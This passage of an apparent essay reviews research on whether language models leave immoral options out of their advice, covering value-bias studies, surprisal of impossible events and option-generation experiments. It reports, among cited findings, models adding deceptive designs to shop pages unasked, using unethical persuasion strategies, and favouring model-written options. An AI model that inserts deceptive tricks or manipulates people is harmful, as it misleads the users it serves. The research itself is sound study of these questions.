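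The following figures are invented, as none of these studies measured how often advice or thrillers offer an immoral way out. Suppose 0.5% of the options in advice are immoral and 30% of those in thrillers are. If a prompt puts 90% of the weight on advice and 10% on thrillers, the chance is

0.90 × 0.005 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0345, or 3.45%.

With 20% on advice and 80% on thrillers, it is

0.20 × 0.005 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.241, or 24.1%.

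In the advice-like case, thrillers have a tenth of the weight but account for 3 percentage points of the 3.45% chance of an immoral suggestion. An immoral suggestion in answer to a plain question would therefore usually come from the influence of thrillers. Such suggestions would also be easy to miss, since ten independent answers would contain none about 70% of the time.

The weights depend on how common each genre is in the training text and on how well the prompt fits it:

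P(g | prompt) ∝ P(g) × P(prompt | g)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the training text contains three times as much advice as thriller. If a plain question about a broken-down car is three times as likely to appear in advice as in a thriller, the odds of advice to thriller are 9 to 1, which gives the 90% above. If the prompt instead begins with rain running down the traveller's collar and a gate that closes in forty minutes, and this opening is twelve times as likely in a thriller, the odds are 3 to 12, which gives the 80%. The chance of an immoral option is then seven times as high, though the traveller's problem is the same.

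Knowing that a web page is about cars reveals little about whether it is a manual or a short story. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted pages by topic, such as transportation or crime and law, and separately by format, such as tutorials or creative writing. They found that topic and format were almost independent. They also show that developers can choose the mixture of topics and formats in their training data. The mixture they derived for a test of common sense contained far more tutorials than the web does. A developer who used such a mixture might make immoral options rarer in the training text without thinking about morality.

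Some evidence suggests that base models follow the kind of text they are given. Mendu and colleagues had six base models continue passages from web pages. The result was toxic about 10% of the time when the opening was safe and 76% of the time when it was toxic. Part of this difference comes from the scoring method, because they judged toxic openings together with their continuations, so a mild continuation could still count as toxic. They also ended the openings at points where a harmful continuation was most likely, so the 10% is probably too high for ordinary text.

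### Copying the omissions or acquiring the habit

If a model does leave hijacking out of its advice, it might have learned the *outputs* of human exclusion, meaning which options people write down after which problems. Or it might have acquired a *process* in its computation that keeps options of low general value from coming up, whatever the problem.

A model that had learned the process of excluding immoral options would look the same on familiar problems as one that had learned only the outputs. An unfamiliar problem could reveal the difference. For example, the traveller could be at a base on the Moon, short of oxygen and able to divert her neighbour's supply in secret. Few people have written advice about this. The process would still apply, because diverting someone's oxygen has the features of actions that usually go badly. A model that had learned only outputs would have to rely on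 the most similar text in its training data, which is probably science fiction in which characters steal oxygen when the plot requires it.

Older models offer some reasons to suspect imitation. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), models had to count the words in a list. GPT-4's accuracy was more closely related to how often the correct number appears in web text (a rank correlation of .84) than to the size of the number (.70). Someone counting item by item would make more mistakes on longer lists, but how often people write a number would not affect their accuracy. GPT-4 gave counts, but its errors suggest that it did not produce them by counting alone.

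A language model's resemblance to humans in the mistakes it makes can also disappear in later models. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) reports that a late version of GPT-3 gave the intuitive but wrong answer to trick questions 83% of the time. GPT-4 answered every question in one set correctly, and 92% of those in another.

Pretraining could in principle also produce a process that excludes immoral options, since a general rule about what advisers fail to mention would predict advice better than a list of remembered cases. But the same model must also predict thrillers, and it would do so badly if the process excluded crimes everywhere. Pretraining is more likely to produce a process tied to a kind of writer, which would operate when the text resembles advice and stop when it resembles a thriller. This would be somewhat like people, who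 think of theft when they buy a bicycle lock. For a question set on the Moon, whether the process operated would depend on whether the model still treated the question as a request for advice.

### Next-word probability and cached value

It is tempting to treat next-word probability as a model's version of cached value, which in the two-stage model of human choice determines what comes to mind. Both condense a great deal of past material into a number that is quick to use, and both can favour a familiar option over a suitable one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) presents a framework for the second point. For a candidate k and a task t, it defines a prior

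π(k, t) = π(k) × π(t | k)

where π(k) is the candidate's share of the occurrences in the pretraining text, and π(t | k) is how often this task goes with that candidate. A candidate with a large prior can act as a shortcut and attract the model even when the prompt favours another. The people who had just had imaginary dental surgery made a similar mistake when they thought of their favourite foods.

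The comparison fails because a cached value records how good an action has usually been, while a next-word probability reflects how often people wrote something in similar contexts. Murder has a low cached value but, in much of the world's text, a high probability. Sensible but dull actions may have a high cached value and a low probability, because people rarely write about them. If a model's suggestions depended on cached value, it would leave out bad ideas, including legal ones like selling the car for a lift. If they depend on frequency instead, it will leave out whatever people seldom write in that genre, good or bad.

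Cached value also ignores present circumstances by definition, whereas a model computes its probabilities from the whole prompt each time. If the prompt mentions a dying passenger, the probability the model gives to taking somebody's car may rise, although the traveller's cached value for that action would not change. People also think of options first and then choose among them. A model that answers without a reasoning trace may lack this second stage, so that sampling the taxi as an option also selects it as the answer.

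Reinforcement learning narrows the gap somewhat, because it adjusts a model's probabilities based on how well its earlier answers turned out, as judged by whoever set the reward.

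## What models say first, and what they treat as possible

It is hard to measure how far a model's answer about the stranded traveller departs from the typical one, because the options don't lie on a scale. Questions about quantities avoid this problem. For example, a researcher can ask a model how many hours of television people watch on average, how many would be ideal and what number comes to mind first. If first answers reflect only how common things are, the first number to come to mind should be close to the average. People's first answers also depend on how good things are, so if models resemble people, their first answers should shift towards the ideal.

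### A score for value bias

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, tried this with GPT-4. They picked 40 quantities, such as sugary drinks in a week and lies in a week, and put each of the three questions ten times, in separate conversations. The third question told the model to be spontaneous and enter the first number that came to mind. They call a shift of this first answer from the average towards the ideal *value bias*, and measure it with the score

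α̂ = (average − sample) × sign(average − ideal) / |average − ideal|

where the sample is the first answer, and the sign is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below. A score of 0 means that the first answer equals the average, and a score of 1 that it equals the ideal. Above 1, it has overshot the ideal. A negative score means that it moved the wrong way.

They also ran the questions at *temperature* zero. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice of words is, and at zero the model always picks the likeliest next word. GPT-4 then put the average at 3.5 hours of television a day, the ideal at 2 and its first answer at 2.5, which gives

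(3.5 − 2.5) × 1 / |3.5 − 2| = 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

So the first answer was two-thirds of the way from the average to the ideal. But an appendix to a later version of the paper lists the first answer as 3.5, which would make the score 0.

Another of the television scores is clearly wrong. Sivaprasad and colleagues report a score of 0.92 for the main experiment at a higher temperature, but their table lists an average of 3.36, an ideal of 1.85 and a first answer of 3.25. The score should therefore be (3.36 − 3.25) / (3.36 − 1.85), or about 0.07.

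The score also becomes very large when the average and the ideal are nearly equal. GPT-4's estimates were 12.02 for the average number of times people wash their cars in a year and 12.0 for the ideal number. Its first answer was 3.34, which gave a score of 434.

The main test avoids this by counting only whether the first answer was on the same side of the average as the ideal. This was true for 24 of the 36 quantities for which GPT-4 gave consistent answers, significantly more than the 18 or so expected by chance (p = .033).

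### The number three

A few rows from the table make the result look much less impressive:

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | First answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 |
| Percentage of students cheating on an exam | 67.3 | 0 | 3.35 |
| Minutes on social media in a day | 144.1 | 30 | 3.05 |
| Hours of sleep in a night | 7.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| Computer crashes in a week | 0.55 | 0 | 3.8 |

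The first three rows count as value bias because the first answer and the ideal are both below the average. But 3.7 calories a day is not a plausible ideal, and GPT-4 seems to have named a number near 3 whatever the question was. It also did so for sleep and computer crashes, where a number near 3 is on the opposite side of the average from the ideal.

A program that answered "3" to every question would have scored 26 out of 36 on this test, compared with GPT-4's 24. The ideal is below the average for 30 of the 36 quantities, and for 24 of those the average is above 3, so an answer of 3 falls on the ideal side of the average. The same is true for cups of coffee and loads of laundry, where the average is about 2 and the ideal about 3.

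A pull towards the number 3 fits more of GPT-4's answers than a pull towards the ideal. The first answer moved from the average towards 3 for 34 quantities, and towards the ideal for 24. Only six quantities had an ideal above the average, so they are the best test of whether value matters. The first answer rose towards the ideal for just two of them, coffee and laundry, which are also the only two of the six where 3 is above the average.

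The answers at temperature zero are even more uniform. The appendix lists first answers for 40 quantities, all between 2 and 4. The prompt's wording may explain this, since a model told that there is no correct answer and that it should be spontaneous could simply name any small number. Whatever the cause, the 24 out of 36 is not evidence of value bias.

### Five hundred concepts

Sivaprasad and colleagues later expanded the study and published it as *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025). They covered 500 concepts in fields such as education, health, politics and travel, and no longer asked for the first number that comes to mind. For television, they asked, "What is the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day?"

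The questions failed for 10 concepts, and for another 46 GPT-4 gave the same figure for the average and the ideal, which left no direction to test. Of the remaining 444, the sample was on the ideal side of the average for 304, or 68%. The probability of this happening by chance is about 5 in a quadrillion. The other models tested were all from 2024 or earlier. The project's web page, *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, gives the total as 15, but the table of results has 14. The share on the ideal side ranged from 54% (not statistically significant) for the smallest Llama 2 base model to 78% for the largest Llama 3 model after post-training.

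The new question probably removes the cause of the threes, because it no longer asks for spontaneity. But the counting still has the old weakness. Suppose that a share d of the concepts have an ideal below the average, and that a model's samples fall below the average with probability q, whatever the ideal is. Then

share on the ideal side = d × q + (1 − d) × (1 − q)

If d and q are both 80%, the result is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. This equals GPT-4's score, even though the calculation assumes value has no effect. If half the ideals are above the average and half are below, the result is 50% for any q, so a tendency to give low numbers can't produce a false positive.

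So it matters how balanced the 500 concepts are. They look more balanced than the original 36. In environmental sustainability, for example, 19 of the 26 concepts are things most people would like to see more of, such as planting trees. Low numbers are therefore less likely to explain the whole result. Sivaprasad and colleagues could easily check this by splitting the 304 by the direction of the ideal, but they don't, and they don't list the three values for each concept.

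Another difficulty, which a change of wording can't fix, is that many harmful things are unevenly spread. Most people may not cheat on their taxes at all while a few cheat a great deal, so the average is well above what a typical person does. A model that accurately described a typical person would then answer below the average, and because the ideal is zero, this would wrongly count as value bias. The model's answer should be compared with the typical value or the whole distribution, which is hard to know for real-world concepts.

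### Glubbing

An invented concept avoids both problems, because the researcher chooses the distribution. Sivaprasad and colleagues made up a hobby called "glubbing". When they asked GPT-4 how many hours a week people spend glubbing, without giving it any data, it answered zero. They then gave it the weekly hours of 100 people, drawn from a bell curve centred on 45, with a grade from A+ to D− next to each number.

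In one version, doctors recommend glubbing and the longest hours get the best grades. In another, doctors warn of serious health risks and the shortest hours get the best grades. In a control version, the best grades go to hours near the middle. The researchers asked for the average or for a sample number, 100 times per version:

| Hours with the best grades | Average reported | Sample |
|---|---|---|
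| Long | 44.94 | 46.72 |
| Short | 44.99 | 36.50 |
| Middle | 45.01 | 44.95 |

GPT-4 got the average right in every version, so the grades did not make it misread the data. But the sample it gave moved up when long hours were graded as good and down when short hours were. A habit of naming small numbers can't explain the rise, and GPT-4 showed no such habit in the control version. This is much better evidence for value bias than the lists of real quantities are.

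The effect is nearly 2 hours upwards and more than 8 downwards. The wording may explain some of this difference. In the version that favours short hours, glubbing is safe "for a few minutes every week", which suggests a small number regardless of the grades. A fairer comparison would use descriptions that differ only in the direction they favour.

The shift persists across many rewordings of the prompt. It appears when glubbing is good for creativity or sleep instead of health, and when the hobby has another name, such as "snoffling". The most telling evidence comes from variants in which the model is told to be accurate. When short hours were good and the model was told to give a number that follows the distribution, the sample was still below the reported average (42.86 against 44.93). Explicitly telling the model not to go lower than likely values didn't remove the gap either (40.35 against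 44.68).

Sivaprasad and colleagues also asked a model to act as a critic and score how likely each sample was to belong to the distribution. When short hours were good, the critic tended to give higher scores to lower numbers (a correlation of −.65). The critic seems to share the bias, so having a similar model check the samples may not correct it. In the human experiments on possibility, by contrast, morality had less effect when people had time to reflect.

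GPT-3.5 and the largest Llama 3 model behaved like GPT-4, but two models from the French company Mistral AI gave samples above the average even when short hours were good. For the larger of them, Mixtral, the sample was 46.86 and the average 45.17. The difference is statistically significant, and the summary of the results counts it as such, but it is in the opposite direction from GPT-4's. When long hours were good, Mixtral's sample was 54.17, so the grades did affect it, but a bad grade for long hours did not push its sample below the average.

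### Patients, teachers and holidays

Value bias could matter in practice if a model gives a desirable number when a user needs a realistic one. In one case study, GPT-4 acted as a doctor and estimated recovery times in weeks for 35 sets of symptoms. For 26 of them, its estimate differed from its own average in the direction of its ideal. For a combination of fever, chills, shortness of breath and skin sores, it gave an average of 4.1 weeks, an ideal of 2.5 and an estimate of 2.7. A hospital that relied on such estimates might discharge patients too early.

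Most of the ideals here are also below the average, so a general tendency towards low numbers could again explain the result. But the appendix lists four sets of symptoms with an ideal above the average, and in all four the estimate was also above it, which favours value bias. Some of the other cases are less convincing. For both sudden numbness and chest pain, GPT-4 gave an average of 12.5 weeks and an ideal and estimate of 12, and the half-week difference might only reflect inconsistent rounding.

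Another experiment, by Sivaprasad and colleagues, tested what models treat as a typical example of something. GPT-4 read descriptions from an earlier study with people, six for each of eight concepts such as "dog" and "grandmother", and rated from 0 to 7 how average, ideal and prototypical each one was. The prototype score combined ratings of how "good", "paradigmatic" and "prototypical" an example was. A 25-year-old teacher who captivates her students and inspires all of them to succeed scored 1 as average, 7 as ideal and 6.67 as a prototype. A two-month tour of Europe, partly by private limousine, scored 0 as an average vacation but 6.33 as a prototype.

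The prototype score fell on the ideal side of the average for 39 of the 46 testable descriptions. The word "good" prompts a value judgement, which inflates the combined score. That doesn't fully explain the result, since GPT-4 also gave the teacher 6.5 when asked how prototypical she was.

Sivaprasad and colleagues also compared GPT-4's value-bias scores with people's and found no correlation (−.02). This counts against a close match between GPT-4 and people, concept by concept. They conclude that the model produces samples in the same way as people but has different ideals. The correlation can't show that the ideals differ, because the score measures how far an answer moves towards an ideal, not what the ideal is. GPT-4 could share every ideal with people and still be drawn towards those ideals more strongly on different questions. A few extreme values could also have hidden a real relationship,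 if the comparison included anything like the car-wash score of 434.

### From numbers to crimes

Value bias could explain why models leave crimes out of their suggestions. If what a model says first depends on how good something is as well as how common it is, a model asked about the broken-down car should suggest hijacking even less often than its rarity in advice would predict. The glubbing experiment supports the idea that value affects samples, at least in some models, but it falls well short of showing that models exclude immoral options from what they treat as possible.

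One reason is that the grades moved GPT-4's sample by only a few hours out of 45. The model gave hours with a poor grade less often, but nothing suggests that it stopped giving them. A model with a comparable bias against crimes would suggest hijacking less often, but it could still suggest it.

The questions also ask about facts rather than what to do. Some of the 500 concepts are moral, such as how many lies people tell, but a model that underestimates how often people lie might still suggest a lie to someone who needs an excuse. In the glubbing experiment, the good hours are good for a person's health and glubbing too much isn't morally wrong, so the experiment can't separate a specifically moral effect from a general preference for what is good. A model with only a general preference would not reproduce the extra effect that an action's immorality has on people's hurried judgements.

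### Improbable, impossible and inconceivable events

Studies of possibility are closer to the human experiments, because they compare different kinds of unusual event. For *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 openings, such as "baking a cake inside", and gave each a probable, an improbable, an impossible and an inconceivable ending. An inconceivable event is one people can't imagine even in a fictional world, because it puts an abstract thing where a physical one belongs.

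They asked 149 people to sort the events into the four categories, with the inconceivable category labeled "nonsense", and asked another 50 to rate from 0 to 100 how likely someone was to do each one.

| Type | Example of an ending | Answers that matched the type | Mean likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | an oven | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | an airfryer | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | a freezer | 63% | 5.0 |
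| Inconceivable | a sigh | 83% | 4.2 |

People mostly distinguished the impossible events from the inconceivable ones, although they rated both about equally unlikely. They called the improbable events impossible only 7% of the time, but they answered without the kind of time limit that made people call immoral actions impossible.

Hu and colleagues then measured how surprising each ending was to a language model. The *surprisal* of an ending c after an opening p is

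S(c | p) = −log P(c | p)

so a less probable ending has a higher surprisal. They averaged over the tokens in the ending so as not to penalise long ones. The models were three sizes of GPT-2 and two of Llama 3, from 124 million to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All five were base models.

Every model tested put the four types of endings in the expected order, with probable endings the least surprising and inconceivable ones the most. A simpler program that only counts word sequences in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens could not separate the four types. The frequency of the endings doesn't explain the models' success either, because the inconceivable endings were, if anything, more common than the others, which should have made them less surprising.

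The results of Hu and colleagues suggest that even a base model makes fine distinctions among things that hardly ever happen. So although hijacking, selling the car and teleporting may all have tiny probabilities as answers to the traveller's question, a low probability for hijacking wouldn't show that the model treats it like teleporting.

Hu and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through ten stages of its pretraining, from 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. It learned to distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones before it could distinguish improbable events from impossible ones. Young children also have trouble with the second distinction and tend to call improbable events impossible. Hu and colleagues stress that they don't claim a direct parallel between training a model and growing up. Children also say that stealing is impossible, so it would be interesting to know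 where immoral events fall in this sequence.

The study by Hu and colleagues can't show whether models inherit the human tendency not to consider immoral options, because it includes no immoral events. Its impossible endings break physical laws, and its improbable ones are harmless oddities like washing your hair with detergent. Results about such events may not carry over to theft, which concerns how people treat each other. *Event knowledge in large language models* found that models were poor at telling likely events from unlikely ones, with sentences such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Hu and colleagues found that models did well, and suggest that the difference may come from the materials, since the earlier study relied on social knowledge and theirs on physical knowledge.

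### A version with immoral actions

Researchers could easily add an immoral ending to each opening. "Getting to the airport by" could continue with "taking a taxi", "riding a horse", "teleporting" or "stealing a car". If models resemble people answering in a hurry, they might give "stealing a car" a lower probability than harmless endings that are equally rare in life, and closer to that of "teleporting".

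But surprisal is a poor measure of what a model treats as possible, because reporting bias distorts it. Hu and colleagues raise this problem and also the problem of fiction. After "The wizard plucked a scale from his fire-breathing", the word "dragon" is very likely, although dragons don't exist. Similarly, a model could assign fairly low surprisal to "stealing a car" and still answer "impossible" when asked whether the traveller could do it.

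A direct counterpart to the human experiment would therefore ask that question. It would use the same five types of action and record the probability of the answer "impossible", since a single sampled answer could hide a considerable minority. It would also need something like the time limit. Models don't get hurried, but a researcher can make a model answer in one word, or let it write a reasoning trace first. Call these two conditions "fast" and "slow", and let I stand for the rate of "impossible" answers. The quantity of interest is then

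(I_immoral,fast − I_improbable,fast) − (I_immoral,slow − I_improbable,slow)

The first bracket is the rate at which the model calls immoral actions impossible, minus the rate for improbable actions, when it answers at once. The second is the same difference after reasoning. Suppose a model called 35% of immoral and 15% of improbable actions impossible in its fast answers, and 5% of each in its slow ones. The result would be 20 percentage points, which would resemble the human pattern. If the immoral actions got the same high rate in both conditions, the result would be near zero, and the model would be more like a person who says "you can't do that" to mean that it is wrong than like a person in a hurry.

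The experiment would also need other questions, such as whether the action is permissible and whether the person should do it. A model might give nearly the same answers to all of them, as hurried people did, or it might distinguish between them even in one-word answers. Sivaprasad and colleagues cite related work by Poulsen and DeDeo (2023) as showing that value influences a language model when it considers possibilities.

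Even a clear result wouldn't show whether the model would suggest stealing the car unprompted, because the question mentions stealing, as it did in the human experiments.

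## What models propose when asked for options

A more direct test is to describe the traveller's problem to a model, ask for ideas and see whether any of them is a crime. Researchers rarely do this. Most moral tests of language models supply the options and ask the model to pick one.

### Choosing from a menu

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) is a typical example. It surveys language models with 1,367 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687 of them one action is clearly preferable, and in the other 680 neither is. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) offers six actions per dilemma, which represent different moral values. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* offers three answers to a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes. Among the students it reports on, 26.9% chose to push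 a man into the trolley's path, 34% to flip a switch and 39.2% to do nothing. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet both chose to flip the switch.

These answers reveal something about how people and models judge an act of killing once somebody has raised the idea. They can't reveal whether anyone would have come up with pushing the man. To recommend an option o, a model has to generate it and then choose it:

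P(recommends o) = P(generates o) × P(chooses o | generates o)

A menu sets the first factor, the chance that a model generates an option, to 1, so the test measures only the second, the chance that the model recommends the option once it has been generated. Imagine that one model generates the idea of hijacking a car in 1 of 1,000 attempts and recommends it half of those times. Another generates it in half of its attempts but recommends it only 1 time in 1,000 when it does. Both recommend hijacking in 1 answer out of 2,000. If hijacking were on a menu, the first model would pick it half the time and the second almost never, so the first would look more dangerous even though it is the only one with anything like option exclusion.

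A menu can also distort the second factor. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), which tests models with a political questionnaire, calls forced choice an unnatural constraint on their behaviour and compares it with open-ended answers. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, forced choice systematically changes models' answers, but researchers disagree about the direction. One study it reviews found that models' choices become nearly random after correcting for the order and labels of the options. Another found that cultural effects grow stronger when models can answer freely. *GYROval* also suggests that explicit wording lets models recognise what a test is about and give socially desirable answers. A menu that lists "hijack a passing car" next to "call a taxi" is very explicit, so it could have this effect.

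### How lists move from one idea to the next

Dracheva and Phillips (2024) make the closest direct comparison of human and model lists in *Different Trajectories through Option Space in Humans and LLMs*. They collected options for various open-ended problems from people and language models, and used similarity of meaning to trace how each list moved from one idea to the next. The models' lists had some of the same overall patterns as the human ones but moved between ideas differently. GPT-3 often returned to clusters of similar ideas that it had already left, while people moved on more steadily. GPT-4 returned less often than people did and spent less time in each cluster.

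For the stranded traveller, one cluster might be ways of getting a lift and another ways of fixing the car. A list in the style of GPT-3 would go from lifts to repairs and back to lifts. A person would be more likely to list all the lifts they could think of before turning to repairs. GPT-4 might name one lift and one repair, and then suggest phoning the airline.

Dracheva and Phillips published this as a one-paragraph abstract that doesn't give the size of the differences, and both models are now several generations old. Their measure also has little to do with morality, since a list could move from decent ideas to criminal ones without a large jump in meaning. For example, borrowing a car and stealing one are similar in meaning because both end with the traveller driving somebody else's car.

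Their next study, *Naturalistic action sampling as foraging in the option space* (2025), tested only people. Dracheva and Phillips gave 134 participants three minutes per problem to list as many actions as they could. One of the six problems was Josh's breakdown on the way to the airport. In another, a man called Heinz can't afford the medication his wife needs. Participants pressed the space bar whenever an option came to mind, which let the researchers measure the pauses between options. Longer pauses tended to go with larger differences in meaning between consecutive options, though the relation was weak and appeared only under some ways of scaling those differences. For Josh, one participant suggested calling an Uber, getting the highway patrol to tow the car, phoning the airport, hitch-hiking and trying to walk. None of these options is immoral. Dracheva and Phillips don't report how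 many people suggested that Heinz steal the drug. They excluded seven participants who may have used AI to answer, a check that any comparison of people with models now needs.

*Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández, 2026) tested newer models on a simpler task, listing animals. It compared lists by 82 people with lists by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers told the models to play people with 30 different occupations, to make the lists more varied, and gave them target lengths drawn from the human lists. Even so, consecutive animals differed more in meaning in the human lists than in any model's, and the human lists covered a wider range. The researchers had expected the models' consecutive animals to differ more. Some temperature settings matched the human lists on individual measures,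 but none matched them on all measures at once.

Small steps within a narrow range don't fit well with GPT-4's brief visits to each cluster, but the tasks, models and measures were all different, so the results may not conflict. *(Almost) Like Us* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, reports that people and models both use flexible and persistent strategies in creative tasks, but that models, unlike people, rely clearly more on one of the two in any given task. This could explain the difference, since a model that is persistent with animals could be flexible with actions.

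If the narrow range also extends to actions, models will leave out unusual ideas of every kind, and they will often omit a hijacking for reasons unrelated to morality.

### Options that go missing anyway

Even when morality isn't involved, models leave out most of the options people suggest. *Automating Alternative Generation in Decision-Making* (Kostiuk, Seyfried and Reed, 2025) took 106 posts from r/Advice, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers for help, and extracted the separate actions users proposed in their replies, an average of 14 per post. Three small models, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, then listed actions for the same posts.

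The models' lists contained between 1.6% and 4.3% of the Reddit users' options, so on average a model matched fewer than one of the 14. The models did little better (2.1% to 6.5%) with the options the person asking for advice had promised to take. But for every ten options from Reddit, they produced roughly 11 to 16 that no user had suggested, and two evaluators found most of a sample of the models' options useful.

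The matching rules explain some of the low overlap. In an invented example from Kostiuk and colleagues, telling a colleague that you ate her cookie counts as a different option from telling both her and the human resources department. Even when two annotators read the same replies, on average 36% of the options they extracted were on only one annotator's list.

The study can't show whether immoral options are among the missing ones, because Kostiuk and colleagues left out posts about moral dilemmas and requests for legal or medical advice. They also told the annotators to remove offensive, sarcastic and joking suggestions. This is sensible for a tool that helps people decide, but it removes the problems for which people would be most likely to suggest something immoral. A few doubtful options remained. One user advised a parent to get the children's vaccines updated "behind your husband's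 back". Some people would think this was right, but it is the kind of underhand solution a model might omit.

It would be tempting to look for such suggestions in the models' lists, but the low overlap makes this nearly useless. The 106 posts have about 1,490 human options between them. Suppose that 30 of these are immoral, and that a model reproduces any human option with a probability of 4%, whether it is immoral or not. The probability that the model reproduces none of the 30 is

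0.96³⁰ ≈ 0.29

so a model with no aversion to immoral options would still miss all of them about three times in ten. It would be more informative to count the immoral options in the models' own lists, including those that no Reddit user had thought of.

### Alternatives that had to be ethical

*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger study, does ask models for options in moral dilemmas. It uses 307 dilemmas, 156 based on film plots and 151 about risky situations that an AI system might face. Each starts with two conflicting options. The researchers added a *compromise*, which keeps a core aim of each side, and a *reframed* alternative, which changes the conflict itself, for example by bringing in someone the original options ignored. People wrote the two added options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the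 other 143.

Thirteen models also wrote both kinds of alternative for each of the 164 dilemmas that already had human-written ones, 4,264 in total. To compare quality, Choi and colleagues showed evaluators pairs of alternatives written by three models and by humans, and asked which was better. The table shows how often alternatives from each of these four sources were judged better than those from the other three.

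| Author | Compromise, overall | Reframed, overall | Reframed, feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29.3% | 23.7% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 58.0% | 67.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 55.2% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 57.2% | 53.5% | 33.8% |

So evaluators preferred the models' ideas overall, although the human ones held up better on whether they would work in practice.

Philosophy specialists also scored a sample of alternatives against ethical checklists. The human alternatives averaged 74 out of 100, and the models' averaged between 83 and 89. One question was whether an alternative avoids violating trust, consent or rules while appealing to them. People scored 74 on it, and the models between 87 and 91. The simplest explanation is that the models wrote clearer and more careful alternatives, since they also did better on almost every criterion unrelated to ethics, and the human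 writers worked through at least 15 dilemmas in about two hours. The gap could also be a sign that people are readier than models to propose something underhand.

The task can't show whether models leave out immoral options on their own. The prompts required every alternative to be "realistic, actionable, and ethically defensible", so a model that didn't propose fraud was only following instructions. The definitions that the human writers followed had the same requirement. The prompt for *Beyond Ethical Alignment* had the opposite problem because it invited immoral actions. Testing what models leave out on their own requires a request that doesn't mention ethics.

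The most striking result in the study concerns choices. Choi and colleagues showed people and 15 models all four options for each dilemma and recorded how often they picked one of the two added alternatives:

| Who chose | Alternatives by people | Alternatives by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| 15 models, average | 41.0% | 82.0% |

People chose human-written alternatives and GPT-5's about equally often, while the models chose GPT-5's twice as often as the human-written ones. Models seem to favour ideas that come from a model. If so, a model asked to rank a mixed list of options may put most of the human ideas at the bottom.

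Choi and colleagues call this gap descriptive rather than causal, because the human and GPT-5 alternatives belong to different dilemmas. Film plots supplied 46% of the dilemmas with human alternatives and 57% of those with GPT-5 alternatives, and the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, the original options might have been less attractive in one group. The steadiness of people's choices is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, since models may respond to some difference between the dilemmas that people ignore. The gap also varied greatly between models. It was 14 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and nearly 52 for Qwen 3.5 122B.

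Choi and colleagues could settle the question with material they already have. GPT-5 was among the 13 models that wrote alternatives for the 164 dilemmas that also have human-written ones, so they could present the same dilemma with either GPT-5's pair or the human pair and see whether the gap remains. They would also have to account for the wording of the prompt, because all 12 models they tested chose the added alternatives less often with a neutral prompt than with the main one, which told them to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict.

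Even if authorship does cause the gap, it affects how options are evaluated, so it would matter for an immoral option only after somebody had proposed it.

### Immoral options on request

Models can produce immoral options when asked for them. *Moral Stories* (2020) is a collection of short stories in which a person has an ordinary aim that can be achieved morally or immorally. The instructions to the writers use a norm about tipping as an example. The person's aim should be something like paying for a meal, which can be done with or without a tip, rather than leaving a tip. Researchers used the stories to have early language models write the moral or the immoral action on request.

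This format is close to what a study of option exclusion needs, because the immoral action solves the same everyday problem as the moral one. A model that writes a plausible immoral action for a new situation can connect a wrong with a problem it would solve. If the model leaves such actions out of its ordinary advice, lack of this ability can't be the reason.

*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025) shows that a refusal isn't evidence that a model is unaware of unethical strategies either. It gave models persuasion tasks, many of them unethical, and scored how much their messages relied on 15 unethical strategies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at rejecting the unethical tasks, but it also used the unethical strategies significantly more.

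People can also produce immoral options on request. Psychologists study "malevolent creativity" by testing how well people come up with harmful ideas, and *Generating evaluating endorsing and implementing malevolent creativity* points out that having such an idea is different from valuing it, endorsing it or carrying it out. Hijacking never occurred to Ana, but she could probably list five ways to steal a car if a novelist asked her to. So being able to produce immoral options on request is compatible with leaving them out the rest of the time, in both people and models.

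In terms of probability, these studies measure

P(immoral option | problem, request for an immoral option)

while the question about exclusion concerns

P(immoral option | problem)

The first can be close to 1 when the second is close to 0.

Evidence from web design hints that models sometimes choose dubious methods without being asked. *Deception at Scale* (2025) studies deceptive designs, such as a false countdown that hurries the customer, in about 1,000 online shop components generated by language models. One paper it cites claims in its title that ChatGPT adds deceptive designs to websites unasked and without warning. If this is common, it fits the idea that a model follows the habits of the genre it is writing in. Real online shops routinely use these tricks, so a model writing a typical shop page would include them.

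A fake countdown is a minor wrong, though, and it appeared in a finished page rather than in a list of options for the shop. We can't tell from the page alone whether the model also generated an honest version.

### A count of immoral options

No published study seems to have counted the immoral or illegal options that models include when they freely list ways to handle a problem, with or without comparing them to people's lists for the same problem. Such lists would be the easiest place to test the claim that models leave these options out.

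The study wouldn't be expensive, because much of the human data already exists. Dracheva and Phillips analysed 323 thinking times for Josh's problem and 482 for Heinz's, and most of those times should correspond to a written option. Researchers could give models the same instructions and have raters mark the immoral options without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them.

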